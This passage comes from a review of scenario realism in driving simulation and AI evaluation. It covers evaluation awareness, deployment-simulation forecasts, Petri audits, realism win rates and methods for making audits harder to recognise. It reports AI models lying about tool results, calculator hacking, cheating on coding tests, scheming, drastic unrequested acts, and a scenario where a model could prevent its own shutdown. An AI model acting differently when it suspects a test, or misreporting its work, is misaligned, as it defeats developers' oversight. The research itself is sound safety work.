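| Liang and colleagues | 30 experienced drivers | 12 videos | Realism of surrounding vehicles' paths | None reported | Median above 3 for every video | 0.714 |
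| Tang and colleagues | 5 raters | 250 edited images | Visual realism; physical plausibility | 75 | 4.31; 4.47 | 0.78; 0.82 |

The ScenGE figures come from 1,200 ratings of videos shown in random order. If drivers could give only whole marks, the average plausibility rating of 4.765 means at least 76% of those ratings were fives. The drivers may have found the videos thoroughly convincing, or they may have been generous. Having the same drivers rate real traffic would have helped to settle the question.

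Tang and colleagues included real images, and the raters did not know which ones were real. The real images averaged 4.58 for visual realism and 4.63 for plausibility, slightly above the edited ones, so Tang and colleagues do not claim that the two kinds look the same. The real images also scored lower than ScenGE's simulated videos, which scored 4.765. Because the raters, questions and material all differed, this is not evidence that ScenGE's videos look more realistic than real images, but it shows that ScenGE's score means little without a comparison.

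A later study, *SAFEGEN* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), compared ScenGE with a competing generator, SafeGen. Thirty licensed drivers used a simulator with a 210-degree screen, where 10 dangerous scenarios were mixed with 40 uneventful stretches of driving so that the drivers couldn't anticipate the danger. The drivers rated SafeGen's scenarios as more realistic than ScenGE's, and some complained that ScenGE's pedestrians moved stiffly. Some of the same researchers worked on both generators, and they had adapted ScenGE to produce conflicts with pedestrians. SafeGen starts from real video while ScenGE uses a simulator, so the drivers may have been reacting partly to the difference in visuals. The study doesn't report ratings for the uneventful stretches, which could have provided the missing comparison with ordinary driving.

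What a realism rating measures also depends on the question raters are asked. Liang and colleagues asked only about the paths of the surrounding vehicles, which is close to what matters for testing driving software. Ratings of visual realism matter mainly for systems that work from camera images.

### What agreement between raters means

The agreement figure from Liang and colleagues is a weighted kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

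kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The weighting gives partial credit for neighbouring answers, such as "slightly realistic" and "very realistic". If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.714 means that the raters agreed 86% of the time. Tang and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is calculated from disagreement instead. Their alpha of 0.78 for visual realism means that the raters disagreed 22% as much as they would have by chance, and their alpha of 0.82 for plausibility means that they disagreed 18% as much.

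Both results are good for such a subjective question. They suggest that the raters understood it in much the same way, so a similar group would probably give similar answers. The raters could still all be making the same mistake.

Agreement statistics are also hard to interpret when nearly every rating is high. Suppose two drivers each rate videos at random, giving five to 80% of them and four to the rest. They would agree on 68% of the videos by chance alone, so kappa would be zero. ScenGE's ratings were so close to the top of the scale that a low kappa would not have meant much disagreement.

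Dissenting ratings can be more informative than the overall result. Liang and colleagues asked anyone who gave a rating below neutral to explain it. In one video, two cars collided while changing lanes at the same moment, and one driver objected, "I don't think this would happen in the real world", although drivers do sometimes move into the same gap at once. Most of the raters accepted the scene, so the overall result was unaffected. But if this driver had been labelling for TrafficRLHF, the choice would have trained the simulator to remove a kind of crash that a driverless car should be ready for. Researchers can catch such cases from written reasons but not from a click on the preferred video.

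### Why plausible scenes can still have the wrong proportions

The rating studies show that plausible scenarios need not be common. On average, the three driving programs that Liu and colleagues tested collided in 82% of ScenGE's scenarios. Ordinary traffic is far less dangerous, yet drivers gave these scenarios nearly the highest possible ratings for plausibility.

Tang and colleagues' images are another example. They included 50 from each of five categories, among them obstacles that block the whole road, such as mudslides and overturned forklifts, and harmless distractions, such as shadows, puddles and fallen leaves. Drivers pass shadows and puddles all the time and may never meet a mudslide, but average plausibility differed by no more than 0.27 points between any two categories. The ratings therefore can't be used to work out how much more common shadows are than mudslides, which is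 information a failure rate depends on.

Physical tests have the same limitation. Liu and colleagues recreated two of ScenGE's scenarios on a closed road and ran each 15 times with a real automated vehicle. In 11 runs of one scenario, the vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian who stepped out from a hidden position. In 9 runs of the other, it failed to steer clear of a scooter while turning left. These results are stronger evidence than a rating because they show that the scenarios are physically possible and that the vehicle has a weakness. But the researchers chose when the pedestrian would step out, so the 11 failures in 15 runs don't measure how often the vehicle would fail in a city.

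Tang and colleagues ran a different check that may be more useful for comparing systems. They ranked 13 driving models on the 75 real images and again on a matching set of 75 edited ones. Of the 78 pairs of models, 70 came out in the same order on both sets. The edited images can therefore replace real ones for comparing how well models handle unusual objects. The real images were a balanced selection of unusual scenes, 15 from each category, so the check doesn't cover the mix of objects that a car meets on the road.

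### Language models as judges

Thirty drivers can rate 40 videos, but a generator may produce thousands. In *Reality Bites*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether a large language model could rate scenarios in place of people, as an "LLM judge". They gave three models written descriptions of driving scenes and asked whether each scene was realistic. The descriptions listed the position, direction, speed and rate of turn of two vehicles every half second.

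The researchers tested the models on 64 scenes they considered realistic because the program that generated them followed rules such as keeping a safe distance when adding a vehicle. They made 512 altered versions by raising or lowering one of the other vehicle's four quantities by 1%. They replayed all the altered scenes and judged them still realistic, so a reliable judge should accept both the original and the altered version. Each model judged every scene ten times.

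Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism*, repeated the test with three newer models. Both studies use a robustness score that combines acceptance with consistency. They count the "realistic" answers for the original and altered versions, add the average of the two counts to the smaller count, and subtract the difference between them. A model that accepts the original 8 times out of 10 and the altered version 6 times scores 7 + 6 − 2 = 11. Scores can range from −5 to 20.

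The score always equals twice the average minus one and a half times the difference. The last column of this table uses that formula to estimate how far each model's answers shifted after the alteration, assuming that models accepted originals and altered versions at similar overall rates.

| Model | Scenes accepted as realistic | Robustness score | Estimated shift, out of 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
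| GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 12.59 | 2.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 65.7% | 9.48 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0% | 5.60 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3% | 10.74 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.7% | 12.37 | 2.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 12.90 | 1.2 |

By this estimate, GPT-5's answers changed least when the scene changed. Wu and colleagues describe it as the weakest of the three newer models because it has the lowest robustness score, but that score is low because GPT-5 rejected more scenes, including many originals. GPT-3.5, a much older model, scored higher because it accepted more scenes.

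The test can't show whether GPT-5 was too strict, because every scene was supposed to be realistic. A judge that accepted everything would score 20 out of 20. The scenes also came from a simulator, not from recorded traffic, so some of GPT-5's objections may have been justified. A fairer test would include recorded scenes and scenes with deliberate faults, such as a car that stops instantly from 60 miles an hour.

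Some of the alterations are also larger than they sound. Positions are coordinates measured from a fixed point on the map, so a 1% change moves a vehicle further if it is further from that point. In one example from the 2024 study, a vehicle's first coordinate is −273.2. If the units are metres, a 1% change shifts the vehicle by 2.7 metres, which is most of a lane's width, and a judge may have a good reason to change its answer.

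The models' behaviour also varied between roads. GPT-5's robustness score was 16.87 on one of the four roads and 7.16 on another. This matters if engineers use an LLM judge to filter scenarios, which Wu and colleagues suggest as one application. Suppose the scenarios are split evenly between two roads, and the judge accepts 80% of those on the first and 40% of those on the second. Two thirds of the remaining scenarios will be on the first road. If the system under test fails mainly on the second, the filter will lower the measured failure rate, even if every scenario that passes is realistic.

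Wu and colleagues also suggest using the robustness score as a target for generating scenarios. Training would then push the generator toward whatever the judge accepts, much as training a simulator on drivers' choices pushes it away from crashes. Engineers who try this should keep some human ratings or recorded traffic out of the training data to check whether the scenarios have become more realistic or the judge just accepts them more often.

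## Recorded use and judged realism in AI evaluations

Unlike a collision avoidance system, an AI model may recognise a test from signs that the situation is staged, and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". If the model behaves better in tests than with real users, the measured failure rate will be too low, even if the test contains every kind of scenario in the right proportion.

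### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether anyone was likely to use the answer. They calculated the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

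These models were answering a direct question, so the scores do not measure how often a model suspects a test without being asked, or how it then behaves. Li and colleagues point out that a model that suspects a test might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

Experiments disagree on how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises other research in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same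 whether or not they said they were being tested.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% when it did not. Recognizing a possible test may make the model act more safely, but obviously dangerous tasks may also both look more like tests and be easier to refuse, which would produce the same gap. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct response, then concluded that the test probably required doing the task and did it.

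Evaluation awareness already limits what testers are willing to conclude. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes the testing organisation Apollo Research on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Apollo did not consider the model's low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence in either direction, because the model so often showed awareness of the tests.

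### Replaying real conversations

One way round the problem is to build the test from real use. OpenAI published a method for this, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
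2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. Another model grades the answer for each kind of misbehaviour.
4. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast. If it flags 20 of 200,000 answers for hate, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.
5. After release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

The proportions come from operational records, as in the radar-based models of air traffic. The method generates only one answer per conversation, which avoids the need to predict how the user would have replied to the new model. In early trials, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

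Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so their misbehaviour rates cover only part of the models' use. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

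When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 27% of tests for scheming (covertly working against its developers), but in only 0.007% of simulated conversations.

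### Predicting which way a rate will move

A developer deciding whether to release a model will want to know whether it misbehaves more or less than the last one. OpenAI already had a test for this, made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this test with deployment simulation on harmful content across three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and OpenAI's existing test did so 7 times.

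Failure rates on the difficult prompts can be a misleading guide to real use. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers. Deployment simulation forecast a fall from 26 to 14. On the difficult prompts, the failure rate rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. The real-use and difficult-prompt results can both be correct, because the new model may have become worse at the hardest requests and better at the far more numerous ordinary ones.

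The gap between 12 and 7 is partly due to the extremism category. No model gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts in that category, so they could not be used to predict a direction for any of the three releases, and all three counted as misses. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Ten cases are too few to tell how much more accurate the simulation is.

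### Where the forecasts failed

A forecast also has to beat the simplest alternative, assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered a prediction that deployment simulation would do this for GPT-5.4, and the results did not support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better.

The method came closer in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where rates barely changed. Developers cannot limit the method to large changes, because they do not know before release which rates will change a lot.

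These examples from GPT-5.4 show the range of results. Rates are per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Lying about tools" means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. It became about three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21, compared with about 3 for a forecast of no change.

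Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of such errors by running GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations, which removed differences in what users asked. The largest errors remained, so most of the error came from the simulation itself. They suspect that the simulated answers were generated by different software from that behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

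The team improved the simulation and revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the data used to check them. After seeing the results, it corrected two mistakes in the comparison. This was still a fair test of the method, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would have only the original forecast.

The errors were usually smaller across all the GPT-5-series forecasts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 when the true rate is 10.

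Recorded conversations go out of date, as radar recordings do. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using only the latest conversations. Even those could mislead if a new model can do things earlier ones could not, because users will start making requests that the records do not contain.

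OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling, but they have not yet tried it. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to adversarial testing, which is still necessary for rare disasters.

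### Simulating tools

Coding agents pose a further difficulty because they read files, run programs and send requests over a network. A single task can involve hundreds of these steps, and a new model may take steps the old one never took. Letting the new model act on live systems could cause the damage the developers want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model compared the real ending of a task with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulation in 11.6% of cases. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure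 to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI has continued to use this kind of simulation. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports running more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's records, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write new final answers to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's private data.

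The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, which is useful for such old data because the true rates range from a few per million answers to more than one in a hundred. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking even showed up with WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations predated the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues made the same comparison with three models, the average error was 2.44-fold for WildChat and 1.75-fold for recent private data.

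The public data worked much less well for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to work in the background, with errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure, because six of the eight misalignment categories are in this group and the average error for all eight was only 3.6-fold. WildChat is still likely to be a poor guide to agents, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

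### Petri and the search for misbehaviour

Anthropic's automated auditing tool, Petri, tests for misbehaviour in simulated situations rather than relying on ordinary use to reveal it. A researcher writes a short description of a situation. An AI model called the auditor then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools, while the model under test responds. A third model reads the transcript and scores the tested model's behaviour. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.

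This makes Petri the counterpart of adversarial search in aviation and driving, but unlike adaptive stress testing, it has no probability model to steer it towards likely failures. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Their absolute size depends on how many of the 181 situations could provoke a given behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary". A Petri score is therefore a failure rate for a test distribution that was not meant to match real use.

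Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by how often they misbehaved on WildChat. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order under both methods. One explanation is that both methods detect the same general quality of behaviour. Another is that common faults, such as making things up, dominate Petri's overall score, which would make the score less informative about the rare and serious failures Petri was designed to find.

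Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of clue that a situation is a test. Some come from the task, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, and the auditor often cannot remove these without defeating the test's purpose. Others come from the environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool whose outputs contradict each other. To remove the environmental clues, Petri 2.0 uses a separate model to reject unrealistic moves by the auditor. Anthropic also rewrote many of the situations, and together the changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

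Making the scenarios more realistic also made the results harder to interpret. In the rewritten versions, opportunities to misbehave appeared later and were less obvious, and some models did not detect them. As a result, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. A lower score could therefore mean that a model declined an opportunity to misbehave or that it did not detect one.

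### The realism win rate

Counting how often a model says it is being tested will miss the cases where it recognises a test without saying so. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) use a realism win rate in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. A language model judge sees a transcript from an evaluation beside a genuine one and picks the more realistic of the two. This is a pairwise query like the one Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer put to their expert. The win rate is the share of pairs, across many genuine transcripts, in which the judge picks the evaluation.

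Kissane and colleagues first applied it to audits for cheating. In five situations, a coding agent had to fix a fault, but no honest solution could pass one of the tests, and the user had told the agent not to change them. The researchers ran 50 audits and compared them with 25 real transcripts from the first author's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The average win rate was 4.6%.

They then gave the auditor a library of real system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give a model), tool definitions and code. The win rate rose to 32.8%. The model under test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the margin of error was large.

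The simplest reading is that Sonnet 4.5's cheating did not depend on whether it thought it was being tested. But Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in. These audits may not have been realistic enough to test that, because a judge that is fooled a third of the time still recognises most of the tests.

Adding real material did not help when the task itself made it obvious that the scenario was a test. In a scenario where the model learned it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near 0% even with real material. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and believable raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The genuine transcripts in this comparison were a mix of coding sessions and public chats.

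### How far to trust the judge

The judge's realism ratings are biased against harmful requests, which matters for safety tests. Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 compare genuine transcripts with one another. It rated harmful requests from WildChat as the least realistic and ordinary coding sessions as the most realistic, although real people had written all of them. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

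Developers who used such a judge to filter tests would discard harmful conversations that really happen, which would lower the measured failure rate. As with drivers' ratings of traffic scenarios, even a win rate of 50% would not show that the tests had the right proportions.

The order of the transcripts also affects the answer. In an experiment with ten Petri transcripts, judges were more likely to call a transcript realistic if it came second. For Sonnet 4.5, moving the evaluation transcript from first to second raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Showing every pair in both orders cancels this bias on average, but a 43-point difference means many answers depended on position.

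The same judges gave different verdicts when they scored transcripts one at a time from 0 to 10. Every evaluation transcript had a lower average score than every genuine one, which would imply a win rate of zero. In pairwise comparisons with balanced order, the evaluations won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Averaging may explain part of this gap, because it hides the noise that lets a lower-scoring transcript win a single comparison. But the gap also suggests that a judge can be confident about a transcript on its own and less confident when choosing between two.

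Single scores have faults too. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes rated real coding sessions as almost certainly tests, and its scores bunched around a few values. Kissane and colleagues found that the win rate changed more smoothly as audits improved, so it is more useful for telling whether a small change helped.

The choice of genuine transcripts also affects the result. Li and colleagues had six models judge genuine transcripts from each of the six. All six found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, by an average of 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same audit would therefore probably have a lower win rate against transcripts from Opus 4.5 than against those from another model. This effect remained even when the judge rewrote up to the last nine messages of each conversation. Li and colleagues recommend using genuine transcripts from the same family of models as the judge.

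### Making audits harder to recognise

The newer methods use much more computing to improve realism. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called critique refinement, in which a copy of the model under test criticises the auditor's moves during the audit. The auditor drafts four versions of each move. The copy explains what makes each version look like a test, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the more realistic of the old and new versions. After two rounds, the four remaining versions are compared in pairs, and the audit continues with the winner.

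Their second method, DISH, applies only to coding agents. It runs the model inside the real software that surrounds a coding agent, such as Claude Code, rather than an imitation, and controls what the model sees. The table gives realism win rates for both methods, as judged by a copy of the model under test.

| Model under test | Standard Petri | With critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding only | With DISH, coding only |
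|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The coding test had just 24 situations, so only the DISH results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Combining DISH with a version of critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model.

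Critique refinement makes audits seem more realistic to the models judging them, but more capable models are harder to fool. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, picked standard audits as the more realistic transcript 66% of the time, and an earlier version of critique refinement raised that rate to 83%. For Opus 4.7, the rate started much lower and rose from 3% to 11%.

Critique refinement also reduced how often models said they were being tested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copy's criticism removes the clues that the model would have remarked on. The model might still notice other clues without mentioning them. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the rate at which models say they are being tested as a lower limit on how often they are aware of it, and their ability to pick out tests when asked as closer to an upper limit.

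More realistic audits produced different misbehaviour. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini, and fell for GPT-5.5. Standard audits tend to make harmful requests openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refuses them. In the realistic versions, the harm emerged gradually during routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 often went along with it even after identifying the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5's high scores had come largely from drastic unrequested acts, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits no longer created the situations that provoked them.

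These changes can't be attributed to evaluation awareness alone, because critique refinement changes which scenarios the test contains as well as how realistic they seem to the system. The audits also matched the researchers' requests less closely, especially with GPT-5.5, which often criticised scenarios without regard to the purpose of the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to near zero. Developers therefore can't correct the results of an unrealistic test by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured rate.

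The extra computing could instead be used for longer audits with more attempts. When Ahlqvist and colleagues tried this with a similar amount of computing, the worst attempt in each audit showed more concerning behaviour than critique refinement had found, but was much less realistic. Even the most realistic attempts with Sonnet 4.6 had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same situations. More attempts are better for finding faults in a model that does not adapt to tests, but realism matters more if the developers suspect that the model does adapt.

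To separate the environment from the task, Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. The tasks were genuine, so only the simulation could reveal that it was an audit. The best single method still had a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. OpenAI's tool simulation came close to 50% with a different judge, but it could copy from the record of the original session and had to invent only the ending.

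## Using expert judgments to weight an AI evaluation suite

Replaying recorded conversations works only for uses that already have records. Suppose a shop's AI agent has so far only explained the refund rules, and the shop now plans to let it pay refunds. The old conversations show what customers ask, but not what they will try once the agent can send them money. Staff who have handled refunds for years could probably make a good guess. Testers could measure how often the agent fails in each type of scenario, then average the failure rates, weighting each by how often the staff expect that type to occur.

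As of December 2026, no published AI evaluation suite appears to get its proportions from experts in this way. The closest examples weight their results by expected use, but the researchers chose the weights themselves.

### Weighting by use

Software engineers call a test distribution an operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that AI developers need one for each group of users, because two people can use the same model for different tasks and see very different failure rates. Zhao also warns against judging a system by the number of faults that testers find. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent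 0.2.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, calculated a weighted failure rate for AI agents that read a chemical's official web page and list its hazard statements. They assumed that 20% of requests would concern chemicals with one hazard statement and 80% chemicals with two or more. They put the failure rate between 3.6% and 6.2% for a system in which three models vote on the answer. When they let the share of single-statement chemicals vary from 5% to 35%, this range widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

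Uncertainty about use therefore mattered less than uncertainty about the models. But the voting system's estimated failure rates for the two groups of chemicals were only a few percentage points apart, and the test covered just nine chemicals. The proportions of each type of scenario matter much more if an agent fails 200 times as often in one type as in another.

Tunctürk and colleagues built on a framework from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). That study also lacked data on real use, so it simulated an operational profile by assigning weights to benchmark datasets.

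### What human raters check now

People already judge the realism of AI test scenarios, but mainly to decide which ones are good enough to use. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 8,356 scenarios in which an AI agent causes harm at work. Forty-five workers each rated ten scenarios from their own occupation for plausibility, and the average was 4.03 out of 5. An LLM judge gave the whole collection 4.81.

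The raters also scored each scenario for rarity. The workers averaged 3.00 and the LLM judge averaged 1.28, so the judge rated the scenarios as much more common. Rarity was one of three measures of how new a scenario seemed, and some raters may have taken it to mean an unusual idea rather than an infrequent event. The gap is still a reason to check an LLM judge's weights against people's answers before using them.

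Mistaken actions by the agent, such as misreading data, make up 30.6% of the collection, while manipulation by the agent makes up 0.1%. La Malfa and colleagues warn that these shares do not estimate how often these actions happen in real workplaces. The language model wrote no scenarios about geopolitical and security risks, and that category exists only because the researchers added real incidents. Workers who rate the plausibility of generated scenarios have no chance to point out a missing category.

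In *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a set of 400 scenarios for studying scheming, human annotators rated 40 scenarios on a scale from 1 to 4. They found the agents' roles believable (3.88) but had more doubts about the agents' level of access (2.88) and whether the tasks could be solved with the tools provided (2.70). An LLM judge gave a sample of 200 scenarios an average of 3.21. The scale reserved a 4 for scenarios where an expert might say "I've seen basically this exact situation before". A scenario about a new permission could not earn a 4, however likely it was to occur, because experts would not have seen it before.

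Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it. This makes sense for studying what causes scheming, but a failure rate also has to count the scenarios in which no model schemed.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a quota of 67 scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk. Two annotators, both students with a background in AI, checked 160 of the generated scenarios for realism, correct labels and suitable tools, and 95.9% of their verdicts were passes. The 12 agents tested behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average. This is the failure rate for a world in which all 16 kinds of risk are equally common and a simulated attacker pressures the agent in every conversation.

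In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), experts rated the realism of five scenarios, including one in which a chief executive relaxes safety standards under pressure, and ranked them by how much they added to the risk of losing human control. The median rating was "realistic" or "very realistic" for four of the five, but the experts disagreed about which added most to the risk. A high rank could reflect how harmful a scenario is as well as how common it is, so the rankings could not serve as weights.

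### Asking experts for numbers

Other panels estimate risks directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks might be over five years. Such estimates may help governments set priorities, but they are too broad to show how often a refund agent will deal with an angry customer.

Murray and colleagues asked a narrower question in their malware workshop. They told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI, then asked them to estimate the group's chances with help from a model that could solve a particular hacking exercise. The estimates implied a chance of 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

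Much of the uncertainty came from a split between the workshop's two discussion groups. One group thought that a model that could do such hard exercises would help criminals a great deal. The other thought the exercises were too tidy to reveal much about real malware work. Each group settled on its own argument, so an organiser who had run only one group would have seen much less disagreement. Anyone who asks experts for scenario weights should therefore have at least two groups discuss them separately.

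In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each part of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often each would try, than about the chance that a given step would succeed. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

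These experts disagreed most about how often people will attempt something. That is discouraging for anyone who wants weights from experts, because this is mainly what testers need experts to estimate. Testers can often measure the chance that a step succeeds by running the system.

### Simulated experts

Such panels take weeks or months, so researchers have tried using language models to simulate the experts. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Estimates also varied less among the simulated experts than among the human experts.

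Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and had the panel estimate it from a description of the agent and other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates on three benchmarks. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the average of the other results.

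These panels could draw on closely related results, which don't exist for a new permission. Hiding the names of the agents and benchmarks removed most of the panels' accuracy. The simulated experts were also overconfident, because the ranges they considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

Adding simulated experts does not necessarily add independent opinions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, estimates from different characters played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 afterwards. Estimates from the same character played by different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 afterwards. A simulated panel should therefore use several models, and even then the spread of its estimates may understate the real uncertainty.

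### A worked design

The following design for the refund agent is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

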